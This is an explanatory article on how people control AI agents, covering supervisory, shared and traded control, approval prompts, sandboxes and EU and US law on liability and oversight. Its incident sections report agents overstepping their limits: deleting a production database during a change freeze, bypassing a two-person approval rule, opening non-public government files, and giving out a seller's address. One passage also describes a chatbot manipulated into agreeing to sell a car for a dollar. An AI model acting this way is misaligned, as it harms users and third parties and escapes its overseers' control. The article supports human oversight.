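# User control of computer programs that can act on their own: supervisory control, shared control and the limits they set

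## Programs that can act on their own, and what controlling them means

A program that can act on its own, which most people now call an agent, chooses and carries out steps with effects outside itself, without a person deciding each step. It may send a message, pay a bill, delete a file or start another program. Ordinary software does such things too, but it follows steps its author fixed in advance. A mail filter, for example, moves every newsletter to the same folder because someone wrote that rule. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. Most agents today rely on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text.

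Researchers disagree about which programs count as agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent practically as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Agents vary in how independent they are, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

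Controlling such a program means being able to set its goal, keep it within limits, see what it is doing, stop it and, where possible, reverse what it did. A limit is a restriction on what the program may do, what data it may use, how much it may spend or how long it may run. Limits matter more as agents move from reading to acting. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools for agents over 16 months, and the share that change something, rather than only look at it, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads show what developers install rather than what their agents then do, but the shift towards acting is clear enough.

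### The airport trip

We use one example throughout. An assistant program has access to its user's mail, calendar, bank account and several travel sites. On Wednesday the user tells it that she has a flight on Friday morning and asks it to arrange her trip to the airport. She gives no budget and has forgotten that a meeting overlaps with the journey. Here are six things the assistant might do.

| Action | Tools | Does the task require it? |
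|---|---|---|
| Find the departure time in the airline's confirmation email | Mail | Yes |
| Check when the user can leave on Friday | Calendar | Yes |
| Buy a $30 train ticket to the airport | Travel site, bank account | Yes |
| Cancel the overlapping meeting and write to everyone invited | Calendar, mail | No: overreach |
| Move the flight to the afternoon because the train connection is tight | Travel site, bank account | No: overreach |
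| Buy a yearly lounge membership because the site offers a discount | Travel site, bank account | No: overreach |

Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the user gave, whether or not it was meant to help. Cancelling the meeting is overreach even if she would have done it herself, because she never handed over that decision. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, discuss a similar assistant and observe that rescheduling a routine appointment may be acceptable where cancelling an important meeting is not. The assistant uses the same tools for both halves of the table, so no technical feature marks the boundary. Overreach is also different from risk, since buying the train ticket is part of the task but still spends her money.

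### How an agent works, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or pay for a ticket. A second program surrounds it, which engineers call the harness, and the harness does everything that has an effect. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two fit together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The travel assistant would run on the same cycle:

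1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the model. The prompt contains the user's request, the maker's instructions and a description of each available tool. Codex adds a passage on which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has and when it must ask the user for permission.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to use one tool in one particular way. For the airport trip, the first call might be a search of the mailbox for the airline's confirmation.
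3. The harness carries out the call.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. With the departure time now in the prompt, the next call might be a look at Friday's calendar.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, perhaps to report that the train ticket is in her inbox. Control then goes back to the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, Bolin notes, and the user need not type anything between them.

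A limit in Codex can easily cover less than the user supposes. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area with restricted access to files and the network, but the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Other tools that the user connects must enforce their own limits. A travel assistant with the same design could have strict rules about files and none about payments. Codex also replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length, because a model can take in only so much text at a time. A limit that the user typed earlier may then depend on how well the shorter version preserves it.

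### Where a person or a rule can enter the cycle

The cycle has four openings for control: before the start, before each call, during the run and afterwards.

Before a task starts, the maker and the user decide which tools the harness offers and which accounts those tools can reach. An assistant without a payment tool cannot buy the lounge membership, even if the model proposes it. The maker and the user can also write standing rules that give a kind of action a permission, usually "allow", "ask" or "never". Because these controls are set before anyone knows what the task will involve, they work best against problems people can foresee, and a user is unlikely to think of writing a rule about lounge memberships.

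After the model proposes an action, the harness can hold the call before carrying it out. It can let the call through if a standing rule allows it, show an approval prompt, which asks the operator to allow or refuse that one action, or pass the call to an automated reviewer, a second program (usually another language model) that judges the call in place of a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. This takes attention, and a user who reads and approves every action has not delegated much work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found around ten actions for each prompt that a user typed, and sometimes more than 100.

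While the cycle runs, the operator can watch the calls, interrupt, correct the goal or stop the program altogether. The program can also pause to ask a question. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops are useful if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic cautions that they may not.

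Afterwards, the operator can read the record, check the result and reverse what is reversible. The train ticket may be refundable, but people have already read the message that cancelled the meeting, and the operator can only apologise in a second one. Anthropic used a model to classify tool calls from its business and developer customers and judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, which would still be about 8,000 in a sample of 998,481 calls. Almost half of all the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and review work before they release it. The share could be quite different for an assistant that writes letters and spends money.

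In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents. They note that people who deploy agents often have to choose between letting the agent run to the end and approving every step, and they conclude that users need controls in between.

### What a program can do, may do and is doing

When people call an agent autonomous, they may mean that it can act alone, that it has permission to, or that it is acting alone right now. Often only some of these are true, and much of the confusion about control comes from not distinguishing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "agency" for the capacity to pursue goals by acting, "action space" for the tools and permissions available to the agent, and "autonomy" for the degree to which it acts without human intervention.

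A program can do a lot of damage if it is able to do something it isn't permitted to do. Wang and colleagues describe how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, the live data of his business, during a freeze on all changes. The agent could still change the database because the freeze withdrew only its permission. If it had held no credentials for that database, the freeze would hardly have been needed to protect the data.

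A program can also have permission to act on its own for hours before using it, and then use it when nobody is present. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a research system whose agent could start a session by itself, without being given a task, once the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy allowed it to inspect, report, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but ruled out payments, publication and destructive changes to the system. After 29 minutes the agent was able and permitted to act alone but was idle, and two minutes later it might be working with the same model, tools and policy.

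To judge whether an agent is under control, a person has to check several things. The list of tools and accounts shows what it can do. The rules show what it may do, provided that something enforces them. Only a live display or an up-to-date log shows what it is doing now. The model's name reveals very little of this. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%, though both groups may be using the same model. Wang and colleagues conclude from the incidents they examine that what a person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how the agent is set up, and not on the model alone.

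### Maker, user, operator and third party

The maker is the company or person that builds the program and puts it on the market. Laws often call the maker the manufacturer or provider. The user is the person on whose behalf the program acts. The operator directs the program at a given moment and can stop it. A third party is anyone affected by the program's actions who neither made it nor uses it.

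In the airport example, the traveller is both user and operator while she sits at the screen. If her office manager runs the assistant for her, he becomes the operator, and she has no stop button even though she bears the consequences of a missed flight. The colleagues whose meeting disappears are third parties. They cannot see the assistant's log and may not know that an assistant was involved. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a person's role helps determine what that person is responsible for and can observe.

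An agent's actions can affect many third parties. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

A person's role should be judged by what they actually do when something goes wrong. Someone who has gone to bed with their phone on silent is not acting as the operator, even if they hold that title.

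### Supervisory, shared and traded control

In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and limits, the program carries out the steps, and the operator watches and intervenes when needed. For example, a person sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, the device switches the heating on and off, and the person changes the setting only when the room feels too warm or too cold.

In shared control, the person and the program work at the same time and jointly produce one action, decision or plan. For example, a photographer frames a picture while the camera focuses.

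In traded control, the person and the program take turns, so only one of them is in control at a time. For example, when a driver switches on cruise control, the system controls the car's speed until the driver takes control back by braking.

Research on supervisory control developed around trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas ordinary people direct agents on open-ended tasks, using everyday language. The division of labour still looks similar to supervisory control. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it, according to a model's reading of the transcripts. But a single task can combine several forms of control. A traveller may leave an assistant to compare trains (supervisory), edit the itinerary while the assistant fills in connections (shared), and take over at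 the bank's login page before handing the task back (traded).

### How long agents now work without a person

Most unattended runs are short, but the longest are growing and the number of people who start them is rising fast. By Anthropic's count, the median Claude Code turn, from the user's prompt until the program stops, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Even so, fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, against 17.3% of those with organisational accounts. Inside OpenAI, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, and employees at the 99th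 percentile used about 71 agent-hours in a day, which requires running several agents at once. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents often still need help to finish long tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Other businesses have given agents less autonomy. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Apart from that survey, these figures come from companies that sell agents and mainly describe software and research work, so they are a poor guide to how long people leave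 agents unattended on other tasks, such as managing a bank account.

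## Why makers, users and society need limits on these programs, and what the law asks of each

An agent that overreaches can harm its maker, its user and third parties in different ways. The maker loses money and customers. The user may lose money or privacy, or be bound by a deal she never saw. Third parties can be harmed by a program they did not know existed. The law covers some of these losses much better than others. It gives a person with a broken leg a clear route to compensation from the maker, but may give none to a person whose assistant has spent her money badly.

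### Makers: liability, recalls and trust

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but the software had no adequate limit to prevent it when somebody was under the car.

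California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The recall was a software update, so it was fairly cheap. The damage to trust was worse, partly because Cruise had left the dragging out of its first crash reports. It later agreed to pay the US road-safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the crash was at most part of the reason.

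In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier for an injured person to claim compensation from the maker of a program. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's own device or on the maker's servers, so it covers nearly every commercial agent. It does not cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

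Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale and whether the maker or an authority has recalled it. According to the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of an agent is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

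A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence makes sense for a ladder, which stays the same after sale, but an agent may get a new model every few months and behave differently after each change. Under the directive, the maker loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause was within the maker's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a company that runs an agent on its own servers keeps control for as long as the service lasts.

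Suppose an update makes the travel assistant delete old attachments to save space, including the traveller's only copies of her family photographs. She can claim the cost of restoring them, because the directive covers the loss of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the price of the lounge membership, or breaches of privacy by themselves. Those are probably the most likely harms from an agent with access to mail and a bank account, and for them the traveller would have to rely on contract law, data-protection law or national rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

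The directive also gives makers a reason to keep good records. If a court orders a company to disclose evidence and the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A maker that can produce the log of tool calls and the limits in force at the time is much better able to rebut such a presumption. It cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability, because the directive forbids makers to exclude their liability by contract.

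Claimants can rely on these rules only through national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and some started late, such as Germany, whose justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. In a state that misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a company. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has notified, and anyone preparing a claim or a product launch should check the entry for the country concerned.

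### Users: money, privacy and unwanted contracts

Many people like the time that smart products save them but dislike what they give up in return. *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a representative survey of 1,007 people in Western Europe, which researchers ran with a home appliance manufacturer and a nonprofit organisation. Respondents feared that relying too much on the products would make them lose skills such as cooking, cleaning or even thinking. They also feared losing control over their data, which the researchers found put customers off more than high prices or poor reliability. The article gives no percentages for these fears, and it covers products such as robotic vacuum cleaners and smart speakers, so it is weak evidence of how people feel about an agent that can spend the money in their bank account.

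The researchers also found ways to make customers feel more in control, some of which don't change what the product can do. In three experiments, giving the product a nickname was enough. (Around 30% of more than 8,000 customers of one manufacturer had named their kitchen machine.) The article also recommends apps that let owners mark areas a vacuum cleaner or lawn mower must not enter. Both approaches may improve sales, but only the no-go area restricts the machine, so someone choosing an agent should look for an equivalent limit.

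A user can believe he has such a restriction when he has none. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Muse accepted a stranger's offer and gave him Robb's address, and within a day the man was outside Robb's home late at night. When he arrived, Muse sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about it. The buyer had driven for half an hour, according to TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, and left angry.

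According to a later Los Angeles Times account, Muse had permission to give out Robb's address, although TechRadar had reported in its headline that it did not. Robb had not understood how far the permission went. He had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, but he thought the agent would still check with him before it accepted an offer or shared the address. In effect, he had given standing approval to a group of actions without knowing which ones it included.

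Muse also apparently suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had explicitly set. Meta acknowledged the error without further comment. These failures need different remedies. A clearer permission screen might have kept his address private, but the minimum price was already clear and needed enforcement, for example a check in the harness that rejects any offer below it.

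Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but disconnecting an agent does not retrieve what it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the newspaper that an agent with access to a credit card reads the whole transaction history in less than a second. A user can also give away other people's privacy. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out that an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to it.

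She can also be bound by what her agent agrees to. In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person. The official commentary treats the program as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the result. The drafters were thinking mainly of systems with fixed rules, such as automatic ordering, but they also foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

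Section 10 of the act has a narrow rule on errors. It helps a person who makes a mistake while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Say the traveller books her train herself and types 11 tickets instead of 1. If the site charges her card at once, she can undo the purchase, as long as she promptly tells the company, takes reasonable steps to return the tickets and has not benefited from them. If the site first showed her a total of $330 and asked her to confirm, the rule does not help her. The company cannot remove this protection in its terms.

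Now suppose the assistant orders the 11 tickets. The traveller's program made the error, not the traveller herself, so on its plain wording the rule does not cover her. She has to fall back on the general law of mistake, the company's refund policy or a claim against the assistant's maker. The lounge membership is an even harder case, because the assistant bought exactly what it had selected. This makes some sense, since the seller cannot see what the traveller told her assistant, and she chose to use it. But it leaves the loss from the assistant's overreach with a person who can rarely inspect the program. A spending limit or an approval prompt before purchases therefore also has legal value, because it may be her last chance to catch an error before it binds her.

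Robb would have to look to Ontario's own electronic commerce law, but its similar rule also protects the person who deals with somebody else's program, who in his case was the buyer. Legislators have begun to notice this gap. Australia's Attorney-General's Department lists agentic commerce, in which agents make purchases, among the risks for which the government will consider changes to consumer law.

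### Society: harm to people who never chose the program

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research public spending on medicine, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Because OpenAI was the agent's maker, user and operator, no outside customer could have limited or stopped it. The Australian agency that ran the portal, a third party, did not know the agent was there.

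The direct consequences were small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. Both statements came early in the investigation, and OpenAI was reporting on itself. Marles also described the agent's contacts with three other public bodies as entirely normal. Two months later, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reported that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

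The government was slow to find out. According to the Information Age timeline, the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australians 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

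OpenAI had no specific legal duty to report what its agent had done. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports mandatory. It also announced a regulator that will be able to evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A reporting duty could have given the agency several more weeks to fix the weakness before someone else found it, though it would not have kept the agent out of the portal.

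The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) protects third parties partly by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that selects job applicants, grades students or assesses creditworthiness, and AI that is a safety component in products such as lifts. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy.

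Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The right column below applies the list to an imagined agent that screens job applications and sends rejections.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong | The recruiter knows that the agent handles foreign degrees poorly, and sees when rejections suddenly rise |
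| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The recruiter judges some applications before seeing the agent's verdict |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 70 is a percentage or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can restore an applicant before the rejection goes out |
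| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | One button stops the run and shows which letters the agent has already sent |

The list works better for a system that recommends than for one that acts. A recruiter has time to reverse a recommendation, but if an agent has already sent a rejection, the applicant may accept another job before the recruiter can reverse it. The power to override an agent is therefore of little use unless there is a pause between its decision and its action.

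Article 26 sets out the duties of the "deployer", the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, except for private purposes. The deployer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. A junior recruiter who can see that the agent is wrong, but needs a director's signature to stop it, does not have the necessary authority to oversee it.

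Neither article is binding yet. The duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, many agents will fall outside the oversight articles. Selling keyboards, booking trains and looking up figures on medical spending are not on the high-risk list, and a traveller who runs an assistant for herself is not a deployer. The articles would therefore probably not have covered the Medicare agent had it intruded on a European portal. Article 55 requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the act defines these by grave outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical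 infrastructure, so an intrusion that exposed some file names might not qualify.

### Where the interests conflict

Giving users more control is not always the right answer, and the hard cases are those where one person's control leaves someone else worse off. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, a short proposal for a workshop on design principles for user autonomy, asked who should control what and when. They define autonomy as the capability to act on the basis of one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Their example is a colleague, Jim, who had video-conferencing equipment installed in his office and then found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He taped a card over the lens and sewed a felt bag for the microphone. Jim's case is easy because nobody else had a good claim to watch or hear him after the call, and they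 would have lost nothing if he had been given a switch.

A shop's customer-service agent acts for the shop but takes requests from customers. It should resend a receipt when asked, but it should refuse to refund something the customer never bought or reveal another customer's address, however firmly she insists. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website instructed its chatbot to agree with anything he said, then got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar. The chatbot could only produce text, and the dealer kept the car. An agent that can issue contracts or refunds needs limits that customers cannot remove by asking.

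Customers also need protection from businesses that use these programs. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a business could deny responsibility whenever its agent made a costly promise, customers would have no reason to believe anything the agent wrote.

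A speed limiter restricts the person who paid for it, for the benefit of other road users. In the EU, limiters hold heavy lorries to 90 km/h, and drivers may not switch them off. New cars have had to carry a speed assistant since July 2024, but drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator, or turn it off. Speeding cars endanger other people too, so the difference reflects both who bears the risk and how much interference legislators thought drivers would accept.

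Something similar could work for agents. The user should be free to tighten any limit, and to loosen those that protect only her. The traveller can let her assistant spend $200 or forbid it to spend anything, because the money is hers. She should not be able to authorise it to read a colleague's private mail, or to get round the airline's security to find a better seat. Many actions fall between these cases. She may well be entitled to cancel a meeting she called, but people who arranged their day around it have an interest in the decision, and it is not obvious that she should be able to set her assistant to disregard that interest.

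Makers and users can also want different things. Robb would have welcomed a prompt before his address went out. But Meta sells Muse as a convenience, and every prompt slightly reduces that convenience. A maker that measures success by how many tasks the agent completes will be tempted to offer "always allow" early and explain it briefly. Competition doesn't necessarily correct this, because customers notice interruptions every day but notice a missing limit only when something goes wrong. Other companies sometimes step in. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports, Apple announced new controls on how much access agents can have to apps on its Mac computers, because users were granting access without fully understanding it.

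### Can a duty of human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in public agencies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, since they tend to defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. If so, the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a system that is too unreliable or controversial to run alone by promising that a caseworker will check each result. When the system then harms someone, the caseworker is the obvious person to blame, although the agency chose the system, a company built it, and neither may have given her the time or information to catch the error.

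Articles 14 and 26 are open to the same objection. An employer could buy a poor hiring agent, train a recruiter to watch it and blame her when it rejects the wrong people. Military policy has faced a similar problem. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation observed that an operator who approves recommended strikes by reflex exercises little if any judgment, even with control over every part of the weapon.

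One answer is to define human control more strictly. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that control is meaningful only if people understand how the system makes decisions, can intervene effectively, and can trace responsibility for the outcome to a person. They add that evidence that overseers took reasonable care at the critical stages provides a clear basis for deciding who is responsible. This would protect a conscientious recruiter from some unfair blame. But it does not answer Green's main point, because a requirement to understand a system does not give an overseer the ability to do so. Liu and Xu acknowledge that people still disagree about how to put the idea into practice.

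The law need not rely entirely on the overseer. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust that people can justifiably place in how the machine performs. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for both. Weapons had to pass rigorous testing before use, and a weapon that could not carry out an attack as its operator intended had to stop the attack or prompt its operator for further input. The AI Act similarly requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage risks and ensure accuracy, regardless of who oversees it. The Product Liability Directive addresses part of the worry about blame. If a defect injures someone, the maker's liability to that person is not reduced because a third party's mistake contributed, so the maker would still be liable if a recruiter or a safety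 driver had failed to press stop.

This reply counters the idea that oversight duties are useless, but Green's conclusion is more moderate. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and to submit both to public review before they adopt it. The reply doesn't undermine these requirements, and the demand for evidence also suits private agents. Before a maker cites an approval prompt as protection against unwanted purchases, it should be able to show how often users who see a prompt for the lounge membership refuse it.

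## Supervisory control: setting the goal, watching and stepping in

Most people who use an agent supervise it. Engineers worked out this form of control in the 1960s for mechanical arms on the Moon. Later research showed that it can save time and prevent errors, but that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails.

### From the Moon to the seabed

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way between Earth and the Moon, so someone on Earth who steers a robot arm there with a joystick sees each movement more than two and a half seconds after commanding it. If she keeps pushing the joystick until the picture looks right, the arm will already have gone too far, and her correction will probably overshoot in the other direction. She can wait to see the result of each small movement before making the next, but this is slow, and it doesn't help if a rock starts slipping out of the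 grip.

In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT proposed getting round the delay by putting a computer beside the arm and having the operator direct it as a manager directs a subordinate. The operator might tell it to pick up the rock, and the computer would tighten the grip as soon as its own sensors detected the rock slipping. The delay would still slow instructions and reports, but not the small corrections that have to be immediate.

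Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could divide the control of underwater vehicles and their arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report now best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. Remote vehicles had already proved useful. Brooks and Sheridan recount in *Superman* that one raised a hydrogen bomb lost off the Spanish coast in 1966, after the crewed submarine *Alvin* had become entangled near it and then kept its distance. But human divers still worked about four times as fast as remote arms. Murky water could also block the operator's view, and the link to the surface could fail, so a vehicle had to be able to continue a simple task, stop or surface by itself.

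With a travel assistant, the delay comes from the traveller, since signal delay is negligible. She gives her instruction on Wednesday morning and may not look at her phone again until lunch. Until then, the assistant has to handle small problems without her, such as a booking page that fails to load, and she has to be able to trust it to leave large problems to her.

### What a supervisor does

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. With today's agents, programming usually means writing an instruction in ordinary language.

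Planning comes before the assistant acts. The traveller has to decide when she wants to be at the airport, how much the journey may cost and what should give way if something clashes with it. She skipped part of this on Wednesday because she had forgotten the meeting. An assistant can find the clash in her calendar, but she has to decide whether the meeting matters more than arriving early.

She then has to turn the plan into an instruction. "Arrange my trip to the airport" leaves nearly everything for the assistant to decide. She could instead write: "Book a train that gets me to the airport by 8:30 on Friday, for $40 at most. Don't change my flight or my calendar. Tell me if anything clashes." This takes perhaps half a minute longer and rules out all three oversteps in our example if the assistant follows it, though the harness would still have to enforce the $40 limit.

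Monitoring means comparing what the assistant does with the plan, which is easier if she knows what to look for. She can ignore forty searches for trains, but she should notice a log line showing the assistant opening the calendar to edit it. She should also check the facts everything else depends on, above all the date and time of the flight.

Suppose a user notices that her assistant is about to book a 5:10 a.m. train. Before she corrects it, she should find out why it chose that train. The assistant may have taken the flight time from last year's confirmation email. If she only tells it to choose a later train, it will still work from the wrong flight, and the later train may be too late for the real one. People often skip looking for the cause because the visible mistake is so easy to fix.

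To intervene, she can correct the instruction, refuse an action, stop the assistant or book the ticket herself. Afterwards she can learn from what happened. She might make a standing rule that the assistant must ask before it uses her calendar. She might also conclude that it compares trains well and doesn't need watching while it does. Brooks and Sheridan count such trust among the supervisor's tasks.

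### The SUPERMAN experiments

Thurston Brooks, a student of Sheridan's, built a system in the late 1970s to test whether supervising a mechanical arm is better than steering it. He called it SUPERMAN, for supervisory manipulation. It consisted of the arm, a computer and a console of buttons, and the operator watched the arm through one or two television cameras.

The operator taught the computer a task by moving the arm to the important positions and pressing buttons to record them. To unscrew a nut, for example, the program went through these steps:

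1. The operator places the hand on the nut and starts the program.
2. The arm grips the nut, turns it by 180 degrees and pulls gently.
3. If the arm meets resistance, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm lets go, turns back and repeats the step.
4. If it meets none, the nut is free, and the arm can drop it in a box.

The operator had to find the nut, because its position changed from one job to the next. The box was always in the same place, so the arm could find it on its own. If the arm hit something, the computer backed it away, sounded an alarm and waited for the operator to decide whether to go on.

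Brooks and Sheridan compared supervision with four kinds of manual control. The simplest used switches that moved the arm in one direction at a time, and another used a joystick. In the other two, the operator moved a "master" arm and the working arm copied it. One of these also had force feedback, which let the operator feel what the working arm was touching. Brooks and Sheridan chose six tasks to resemble work on the seabed: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets, turning a valve and digging with a shovel.

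Over 680 runs, supervisory control worked better than the switches and the joystick, often better than the master arm without force feedback, but rarely better than the master arm with it. In the sorting and digging tasks, operators worked faster with either kind of master arm than as supervisors. Brooks and Sheridan noticed that people using a master arm adapted their movements as they went, while the computer followed fixed paths. Supervision helped most in fetching and returning tools, where the operator only had to press a button, and it helped untrained people more than trained ones.

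In nearly every comparison, operators also made fewer errors, such as collisions and dropped objects, when they worked as supervisors, though the margin over the master arm with force feedback was sometimes too small to mean much. But supervision introduced a new kind of error. Brooks and Sheridan report in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that people sorting blocks sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket. Similarly, if a traveller types the wrong date, her assistant can follow the instruction correctly and still book a train for the wrong day.

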